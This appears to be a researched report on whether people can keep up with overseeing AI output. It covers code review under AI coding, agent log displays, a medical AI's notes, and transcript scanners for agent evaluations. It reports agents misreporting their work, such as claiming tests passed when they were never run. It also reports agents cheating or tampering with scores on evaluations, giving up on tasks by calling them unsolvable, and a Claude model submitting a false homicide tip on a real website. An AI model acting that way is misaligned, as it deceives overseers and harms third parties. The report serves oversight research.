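| Since AI-assisted coding began | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
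| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Review drains me more | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |

The last row comes closest in this case to showing that reviewers themselves have weakened. It is weak evidence of a loss of ability, because respondents were comparing their present mood with a remembered one. Only 9% of those invited responded, and developers who resent their review load may have been more likely to do so. The question was also about code review, so someone who has lost patience with reviewing code may still read a novel or a design document with full attention.

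The interviews suggest that reviewers have more lines to review and more work to do on each one. They used to adjust their scrutiny to the author and could skim a careful colleague's work. Now they often don't know how much of a change its author has read. One developer said that every change needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code". Others described asking an author why the code worked a certain way and being told that the AI had done it. The reviewer then has to work out the purpose of the change as well as check it.

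AI review tools had not solved the problem. Almost all respondents had seen comments from an AI reviewer, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Most thought it had made their reviews better and faster. But people who used it more did not report less difficulty in keeping up, and those who had used it at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. This doesn't show that the tools add to the load, because overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, as some interviewees said they had done.

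However, the tools can also give reviewers more to read. More than half of the respondents said AI comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time, and a similar share said the comments missed important issues. A reviewer then has to read both the code and the comments, and decide which comments are right. RADAR avoids this for the changes it approves because no person reviews them. At one mid-sized company that Newman and colleagues cite, an order to double output with AI also doubled the review load, and AI review largely replaced human review.

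### More code, slower approval

Records of what developers did are a useful check on complaints about workload. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from Jellyfish, which makes software that tracks engineering teams' work. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison assumes that, without the tools, these firms would have changed in similar ways.

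The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and submitted changes by 23%. The number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Much of the extra code stalled in review. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with a sample of 655 firms and data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Lines of code rose by 44%, submitted changes by 35.7% and completed tasks by 13.7%, though the last result was borderline. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

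Woodruff, who writes about software development, had argued days earlier that most teams respond to the flood of code by approving it unread. He withdrew the claim after reading the revision, and now thinks that the typical firm is reading harder. His own summary of the figures supports a more modest version. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into writing code. Since lines of code rose by 44%, the labour per line stayed almost exactly the same:

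1.434 / 1.44 ≈ 1.00

Firms seem to have kept up their review effort by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. If each review had taken 58.5% more work, the total labour spent on review would have more than doubled, because the number of changes also rose by 35.7%. Much of the extra review time was therefore probably spent waiting between rounds of comments.

Reviewers who keep spending the same effort per line may still find a smaller share of faults, especially if the code is worse or the changes are longer. The flat number of bug reports is mildly reassuring, but bugs are reported only if someone notices them. Woodruff also points out that firms that pay to have their engineering measured may be more disciplined than most.

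Firms can't easily solve the problem by hiring more reviewers. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew that part of the code, and a new employee takes time to learn it. There will also be strong pressure to review less. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. A manager who saw those two numbers could shorten recorded approval times by investing in smaller changes and better tests, or by telling people to approve faster.

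Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also find that human steps hold back the gains from AI. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. In the standard formula, with AI effort A, human effort H and, for simplicity, equal weights, output is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3

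If AI effort triples while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. These percentages are illustrative because they assume equal weights for AI and human effort, but human effort limits output whatever the weights. This limit is consistent with what Demirer and colleagues found in app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not increase.

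### Unreviewed changes in open-source projects

In public projects, anyone can check whether a person commented on a change before it was merged. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), an early analysis, found that reviews of changes from OpenAI's Codex agent took about a tenth of the usual time, and questioned how deep those reviews went. Review time alone doesn't show how deep a review was, because easy changes also go through quickly.

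Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed such projects for longer. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had dropped towards 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. Developers may have merged agents' work unread while it was a novelty, then begun to treat it like people's work.

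However, whether agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones depends heavily on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' changes get more independent review if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues with the opposite trend, in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Both trends can be real if more people in a project review agents' work while each reviewer gradually becomes less strict.

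Agarwal and colleagues concluded that such records could not explain what was happening, so they built a theory from 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. In this theory, the effect of agents on software depends mainly on how a team organises its reviews and how much expertise its reviewers have. The theory provides only hypotheses, because people who post about code review are not a representative sample of those who do it, and some of the posts may be AI-written.

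So far, agents' code that passes review does not look worse than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. This doesn't mean that agents submit equally good code, since reviewers had already rejected or corrected the worst of it, and people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks.

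The average also hides large differences between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared how often projects later reversed changes from five agents. The odds of a reversal were half the baseline for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. Claude Code's median change was about eight times as large as the other groups', and its changes waited longer for a first review. A team that picks an agent with few reversals and asks it for small changes might give its reviewers much less to read without needing a new review system.

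### Weaker reviewers or more work

A review backlog can grow because reviewers have slowed down or because they are receiving more work, and its growth alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week and receives 105. After 20 weeks, 100 changes are waiting. The same backlog would build up if the team received 100 changes a week but could review only 95.

The growth in code at Meta strongly supports the view that people's capacity was always limited and the volume has grown. If the amount of code had stayed the same, reviewers would have had to lose about two thirds of their capacity in a year to face the same pressure. The evidence on reading and attention doesn't suggest a loss that large, even over decades. Adams and colleagues also write that reviewers had generally kept up before, and the workforce can't have changed much in a year. The delays in Chen and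 Stratton's data likewise followed the adoption of agents.

This evidence does not exclude a smaller decline in capacity. If Meta's reviewers had become 10% worse at finding faults, the tripling of code would hide it, because none of these studies planted errors in live work to measure how many each person caught. The loss of patience and focus that Newman and colleagues found could be ordinary tiredness from too much review, or it could come from using AI, and the survey can't separate the two. One reason to suspect AI is that most respondents now use it for review, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on it.

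The remedies respondents chose fit the diagnosis of overload. Asked to pick the two most helpful measures they had used or seen, apart from AI review, 27% chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26% chose more explanation of what the author intended. Only 10% chose training or knowledge-sharing sessions. This does not prove that training would fail, because people are poor judges of their own weaknesses. But the two most popular measures reduce the work of the next review whether or not the reviewer's attention has weakened.

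## How the record is shown: a web agent's log and a medical AI's notes

Overloaded reviewers could get through more work if the record of an agent's actions were easier to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this idea with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system. In Magentic-UI, an AI agent looks things up and fills in forms on websites while a person supervises. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with AI agents.

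Magentic-UI shows users almost everything the agent does. One side of the screen lists the plan and every action with the reason for it, in text, with summaries in between and a final answer at the end. On the other side, users can watch the browser live or page through screenshots.

### Three errands on the web

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations.

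The mistakes were small, but they changed the answer. In six aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled through the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the screen. In the one failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the basket contained two.

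Participants found the log wordy and repetitive. Many looked at the final answer first and opened the log only if something seemed wrong. This is a poor way to catch an estimated ticket price, because an estimate looks like any other price. Some had doubts and still didn't check. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. But uncorrected errors weren't always oversights. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought that was good enough.

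### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification had a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct and a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. The full log was always available.

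With each display, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one correct. They could also say they had too little information to tell, and the researchers accepted that response as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6 min 30 s |
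| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8 min 45 s |

(Counts worked out from the percentages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.)

People did best with the specification on both kinds of answer, so it didn't simply make them more suspicious. But they also took over two minutes longer with it and went back to the full log more often, so some of the gain may have come from extra reading. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier.

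The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent had worked sensibly; one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart of the aquarium task would encourage this mistake. Opening the website, finding the prices, multiplying by four and comparing the totals is the right procedure, but it gives the wrong result if one of the prices is a guess. The full log is long enough that a reader could miss the guess, and a summary of the steps may leave it out.

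People also use the process to find errors, so removing it doesn't solve the problem. One participant caught a wrong answer by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required it to do. Some people felt lost when shown the specification and the citations because they couldn't tell where each piece of information belonged in the agent's work.

### Faster and more confident

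The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant log line and the matching screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

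g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

Here M₁ is the average with the new display, M₀ the average with the ordinary log, s the typical spread of the individual results, and J a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. When people recognised a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the log. The spread was about 61.7 seconds and J about 0.97, so

g ≈ 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

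By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the times follow bell curves, a g of −0.65 means that a randomly chosen judgement made with the new display would be faster than one made with the log about 68% of the time.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, all answers | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
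| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people recognised an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. The reported averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary log. People missed 11 errors with each display, and the main change in those cases was that they were more confident with the new one.

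A sample of 12 is large enough to reveal a common problem. If 10 of 12 aquarium calculations are wrong, the true failure rate for that task, agent and kind of user is probably between 55% and 95%. But 12 people are far too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 240 people, each using both displays, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. The interval for accuracy includes both a large benefit and some harm, so the study does not show whether the display affects accuracy.

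The results on speed and confidence also need caution. Across all answers, people saved only 12 seconds, or 5%. The larger saving applies only to the errors they recognised, which may have been easier in one condition than in the other. The interval for the difference in confidence barely excludes zero, and this difference is the most striking of several comparisons. The interval was also calculated as if judgements by the same person came from different people.

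*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), a similar study, makes the overall pattern more credible. It first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Its software picks out the web pages the agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's filters and search terms applied and the relevant passages highlighted. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with this software and four with source links, and had access to the full log in both cases. When they reached the correct answer, they took 130 seconds with the live pages and 168 with the links. Their confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the live pages and 4.8 with the links. Of the 28 wrong answers in each condition, they corrected 19 with the live pages and 17 with the links, a difference that could easily be chance.

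Across the two studies combined, people dealt correctly with 32 of 52 wrong answers using the new displays and 30 of 52 using the old ones. The comparison is rough because the tasks weren't identical. Even combined, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points with the new displays to a gain of about 23.

These results count against the strongest version of the claim that no design can replace careful reading. On short web searches, people seem to catch about as many errors in somewhat less time. But they still missed around four in ten errors on tasks that took about four minutes or less, so fading stamina is unlikely to explain the misses.

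### When the agent writes its own summary

The researchers made the displays in the Magentic-UI studies by hand and kept them faithful to the log. In everyday use, the agent often writes the summary itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such summaries with the logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical summary contained four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

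Much of this loss is unavoidable, since a report that included everything would be as long as the log. False claims are a more serious problem. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload.

The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled that plan and the less it resembled the log. This makes the "reasonable process" mistake more likely, because the sensible steps in a report may be ones the agent intended to take rather than ones it took. The measure is crude, however, because it sorts actions into only six types and relies on an AI model to extract the plans from the agents' text. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about one in five of the extracted steps wasn't in the text.

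### A doctor signs off an AI's notes

Medical oversight offers a different way to save the overseer's time. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. After the interview, it writes a note in a format doctors already use, with sections for what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. An experienced doctor sees the transcript, note and message side by side, can edit the last two, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

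Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same patients and wrote notes under the same rules. The overseeing doctors didn't know who or what had written each note.

Overseeing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a doctor had taken in an earlier study, mainly because the overseeing doctor no longer has to interview the patient. The display may have added some time. Doctors spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's notes than on those of the human groups, probably because g-AMIE's were considerably longer.

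Independent doctors then judged the overseeing doctor's decision appropriate in 50% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 40% and 28% in the two human groups. In another 43% of g-AMIE's cases, they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 7%, they thought there had been too little information to decide.

The overseers' edits improved the list of possible diagnoses in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. In the two human groups, edits improved the list in 12 and ten cases. One likely reason is that g-AMIE's lists were better to begin with, so edits were less likely to improve them and more likely to make them worse. Many edits also had other purposes, such as advising more urgent care, which a rating of the diagnosis doesn't measure.

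Overseers were better at correcting invented or missing facts, and did so consistently, according to an informal review of the edits by Vedadi and colleagues. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore listed an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor can find that kind of mistake by comparing the note with the transcript beside it. A doubtful diagnosis is harder to fix because the transcript doesn't state the right one.

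In later interviews, seven of the overseeing doctors said they liked the familiar format but found editing mentally demanding, partly because they had to write for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. They wanted bullet points instead of the long paragraph in which g-AMIE recorded the patient's account. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the longer notes increased the mental load, but they didn't test shorter versions. Overseers still rated the experience of reviewing g-AMIE's cases more highly than that of reviewing the human groups' cases.

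### Why saving effort and finding errors can come apart

To check an answer, a person has to find the relevant evidence and then judge it. Links, highlights and live pages make evidence easier to find, which saves time whether or not the person judges it correctly.

If finding the evidence is most of the task, a better display can improve accuracy too. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, gave 20 people multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. With a tree diagram of the agent's steps, they answered 95% correctly in an average of 44 seconds, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with the ordinary text output. But someone asked where the agent went wrong knows there is an error to find, and the correct answer is among the options. The participants in the aquarium task had no such hint that one of the ticket prices was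 a guess.

Displays built from the agent's actions are also weak at showing what it failed to do. Zhang and colleagues' software shows the live pages that support the agent's answer, but the agent may never have opened a page that would contradict it. The checklist in the third Magentic-UI study could also mislead, because a requirement got a green tick if the log wrongly stated that the agent had met it. The researchers suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. Plain-English explanations of code similarly made Kaufman and Murali's programmers more confident but no more accurate.

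The ticks could do more harm in ordinary use. Errors are rarer there than in the third study, so the prevalence effect could make people even less likely to check what is behind a tick. Prompts that make people examine the evidence before they accept an answer might help, but neither study tested them.

Lists of assumptions are more promising because they point out choices the agent could have made differently. If a line states that the family lives outside Washington, a parent in Seattle can see the mistake without reading the log. Participants in the second study praised these lists, and two used them to find errors. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that interfaces show how the agent has understood the user's expectations and flag any departure from them. Both ideas work only if the assumption or departure is detected. The researchers detected these by hand in the Magentic-UI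 studies, but a working product would need an AI system to do it reliably.

A larger trial suggests that preventing errors may be more effective than displaying them better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of sharing control between 48 users and an agent on live websites. The agent took fewer problematic actions under strategies that relied on a plan, but once a problematic action was visible, those strategies did not improve users' success at intervening as much.

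The engineer with the refund code could apply this before the agent starts work. Anyone who knows payment systems could write down, without reading any code, that a refund must go out only once, even if the bank replies late. With that requirement at the top of her screen, the engineer would know which two files to compare. She would still have to compare them herself, even if the agent had put a green tick beside the requirement.

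## Evaluation transcripts too long to read in full

A better display can help a person check one agent's log, but people who test AI agents on sets of tasks may get thousands of logs from a single round of testing. They usually report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, which a computer can calculate without anyone reading the logs. The pass rate does not show why an agent failed or whether it succeeded honestly.

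The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. The institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI, found that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and that another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages said in effect that the task was impossible with the information provided. A pass rate alone does not distinguish these problems from a lack of skill.

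An agent can fail because the task itself is broken. On InterCode, a set of hacking exercises, some of the software packages that agents tried to use were missing. Once researchers installed them, the success rate of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rose from 68.6% to 78%. An agent can also pass without solving the task as intended, by looking up the answer online or finding it in a file that the designers forgot to hide. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes how it used AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests.

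Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. The transcripts show that it refused ten of the others and that missing software made six more impossible. It also looked up the answer in five of the 60 tasks it passed. Without refusals, broken tasks and cheating, it might have passed anywhere from 55 to 76 tasks.

### Fifteen hours for one transcript

Language models handle text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token of English equals about 0.75 words. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert, in a 2019 review of 190 studies, estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 240. A long agent run can produce a transcript of 300,000 tokens. To read it once takes

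300,000 × 0.75 / 240 ≈ 938 minutes ≈ 15.6 hours.

Evaluators also repeat each task, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If they run 100 tasks ten times each, they have 1,000 transcripts, which would take about 15,600 hours to read. Someone who read for seven hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about ten years to finish.

Both rates are for ordinary prose, and most people read code and logs more slowly. Brackets, file paths and invented names use up tokens without forming words, which makes converting tokens to words unreliable. Readers also have to keep going back to check what a variable contains or which folder the agent was in when it deleted something. In the experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reviewers spent about 30 minutes on their first large code change, which had either 233 or 490 lines, so they read roughly 12 lines a minute. If a line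 contains about ten tokens, that is 120 tokens a minute, compared with 320 for prose. At that rate, a 300,000-token transcript would take about 42 hours to read.

Readers can save time by skipping text that rarely needs close attention, such as a thousand lines of installation messages, but they have to know which parts are safe to skip.

There is so much text that a decline in reading capacity would make little difference. If evaluators read 10% more slowly than their predecessors, the reading would take eleven years instead of ten. The evidence from evaluation therefore supports the diagnosis that human capacity was always limited and the volume of text now exceeds it.

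### How an AI reads first

Evaluators now leave most of the reading to scanners, programs that search logs for a pattern. The simplest look for particular words, while others use a language model to judge what happened.

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the second kind from Transluce, an AI research organisation. A user can ask Docent the same question about every transcript, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. A language model answers for each transcript separately, and a later step groups the answers by cause. Transluce used this method to investigate why one OpenAI coding model did worse than another on a benchmark, partly by comparing a successful run with a failed one at the same task.

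Docent's report cites the runs behind each claim, so a person can check a claim without reading everything. But a step that works from earlier answers can cite only those answers, not the transcripts behind them, so the user has to trace the claim back through the analysis plan, which Transluce calls the "audit trail".

To count how often an agent cheats, people first have to define cheating. Docent helps them turn a vague word into a rubric, a detailed set of rules that an AI judge can apply to each transcript. Defining the word can be hard even before any AI is involved. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, notes that people disagree about what counts as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user too readily.

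The AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs collaborated on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes a scanner that uses a model to check whether a fault in the test setup prevented the agent from completing its task. The model answers yes or no, explains its answer and cites numbered messages in the transcript, so an evaluator can go straight to a cited message and read a few on either side. The AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists other scanners, which look for refusals, attempts to use unavailable tools, and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

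Companies can combine both kinds of scanner to cover far more text than people could. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about a hundred years to review just those.

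AI scanners also miss things, so evaluators have to test them before relying on their results.

### Checking the scanner against people

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a procedure for this. The paper brings together researchers from the AI Security Institute, CAISI, the independent evaluator METR and other organisations. Before building a scanner, evaluators define their question, organise the logs, read some of them and settle on signs that a scanner could detect. The paper warns that people are often tempted to skip the reading. Once the scanner exists, they validate it in a loop:

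1. Run the scanner on the transcripts.
2. Choose a sample that covers every category the scanner uses, and include transcripts in which it found nothing.
3. Have people label the sample, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers. One careful person is enough for a factual question, such as whether a command failed. A question such as whether a reply was harmful needs several, because they will often disagree.
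4. Compare the labels with the scanner's answers, correct the instructions and run it again.

The paper's example began with a surprisingly low score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. The researchers ran each task ten times, for 400 attempts in total. When they read some of the failed attempts, they found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They tried a scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the models had phrased refusals in many other ways.

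They then had a language model grade the transcripts using four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without openly refusing) and critical refusal (never attempting it). In early trials, the model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers clarified its instructions. One researcher labelled a validation sample by hand.

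On 400 samples, the scanner chose the same one of the four labels as the researcher 99.0% of the time. For the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, the paper reports an F1 score of 0.998. This score combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of refusals the scanner found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect scanner scores 1. With 400 samples, a score of 0.998 allows only one mistake. It also implies that at least half of the samples contained refusals, if the researchers calculated the score for refusals in the usual way. If only one transcript in 200 had contained a refusal, a random sample of 400 would have included about two, far too few to measure how often the scanner misses refusals.

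The scanner's labels matched the human labels almost every time, but the definition of indirect refusal was too narrow. The researchers noticed this only because they looked at what the agents had done. While reviewing the results, they saw that some agents had abandoned a task and claimed it was unsolvable. They widened the definition to include this and ran the scanner again.

The example is more useful for demonstrating the method than for measuring how well it works. The paper describes 400 attempts at 40 tasks, then a database of 1,247 transcripts from 15 tasks, and it names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. The researchers also tested the revised scanner on the same validation set that had prompted the revision. A new sample would have been a harder test, because a scanner can improve on the examples used to revise it without improving on others.

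A good result for one scanner also doesn't guarantee a good result for another. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) followed the same seven steps to check whether models' final answers matched their reasoning. It tried three models as the judge and found that the choice mattered. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to repeat the validation whenever they change the model.

### Rare behaviour and small samples

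If a behaviour occurs in a share p of transcripts, someone who reads n of them at random will see it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an agent tampers with its own score in one run out of 1,000. The table shows how little an evaluator learns from reading a small sample of runs. The third column gives the highest tampering rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, if the evaluator finds no tampering in the sample.

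| Transcripts read | Reading time at 15.6 hours each | Highest plausible rate if none shows tampering | Chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156 hours | 26% | 1% |
| 50 | 781 hours | 5.8% | 5% |
| 300 | 4,688 hours | 1.0% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 46,875 hours | 0.1% | 95% |

An evaluator who reads 50 transcripts and finds no tampering can rule out a tampering rate of one run in ten, but not one in 50. One person would have to read for about 30 years to be reasonably sure of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000.

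A scanner covers all the transcripts, but people still need to read a large sample to find out how much it missed. Suppose it goes through 10,000 transcripts and flags 60 for tampering. People check all 60 and confirm 45, so three quarters of the flags are right. They can do this quickly because each flag comes with a passage.

The 9,940 transcripts that the scanner did not flag are harder to check. If people read 200 of them in full and find no tampering, the true rate among the unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 148 missed cases. The scanner may therefore have caught every case, or as few as 45 of 193 (23%). Reading those 200 transcripts would take more than 3,000 hours, and a tired reader who has seen only clean ones might overlook a case, as people do when targets are rare.

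Dubois and colleagues suggest some ways round this. Evaluators can start with a broad scanner, such as one that flags any internet use, and then read the flagged transcripts to see which agents cheated. If the scanner catches nearly all internet use, few of the remaining transcripts should contain that kind of cheating. Evaluators can also plant artificial examples. If a scanner finds 30 out of 30 planted cases, it probably finds at least 90% of cases like them. But evaluators can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, and the researchers' first definition did not cover agents that gave up on "unsolvable" tasks. The researchers leave open how large a validation sample should be.

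### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about homicides, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It submitted a form about a real unsolved murder, writing "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

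The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. It describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

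The police statement also gives the date 28 September, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), a machine-written review of the coverage. Anthropic apparently discovered the submission that day. If so, the company took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to inform the police.

Fortune's account doesn't explain how Anthropic found the tip, and the dates alone don't establish that the delay happened because nobody read the transcript. Perhaps nobody opened it until late September. But a scanner may have checked it earlier for something else, or a person may have seen it and assumed that the website was a copy made for testing. Anthropic had been searching old transcripts for unintended internet access in the preceding months. A similar search may have turned up the tip, though the timing is the only reason to think so.

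Poor reading stamina probably doesn't explain why the false tip was missed. Filling in a form usually takes only a few steps, and most readers would see the problem with a model offering information about a real murder. Knowing which transcript to open is much harder. If the tip was in one of 100,000 transcripts, someone who read 3,000 at random had about a 3% chance of finding it. A scanner could have checked every transcript for forms submitted to real websites, but only once somebody had thought to look for them.

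Anthropic responded by cutting web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). As long as that restriction works, a model in one of those tests cannot send the police a false tip, even if no one reads the transcript.

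## Long proofs checked by computer

A scanner can overlook misbehaviour in a transcript, partly because nobody can give it an exact rule for what counts. Mathematicians do have an exact rule for proofs, which is that each step must follow from the earlier ones. A small program can check this for millions of lines, but until recently mathematicians checked almost every proof by reading it.

### How mathematicians read proofs

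Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged whether six short proofs were valid. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three with clear mistakes, and the students did not. But the mathematicians disagreed about the other three, splitting six to six on one. One mathematician thought this proof was probably valid but worried about "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".

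Some of the mathematicians may have missed a problem that others saw, or they may have had different standards for how much a proof can leave out. Fading attention is an unlikely cause, because they spent only about two minutes on each proof. In an earlier study by Weber, which Inglis and Alcock summarise, eight mathematicians judged four of the same proofs. All eight agreed on two of the proofs, and one or two dissented on each of the others. Both samples are small, but the results count against the common belief that experts always agree on whether a proof is valid.

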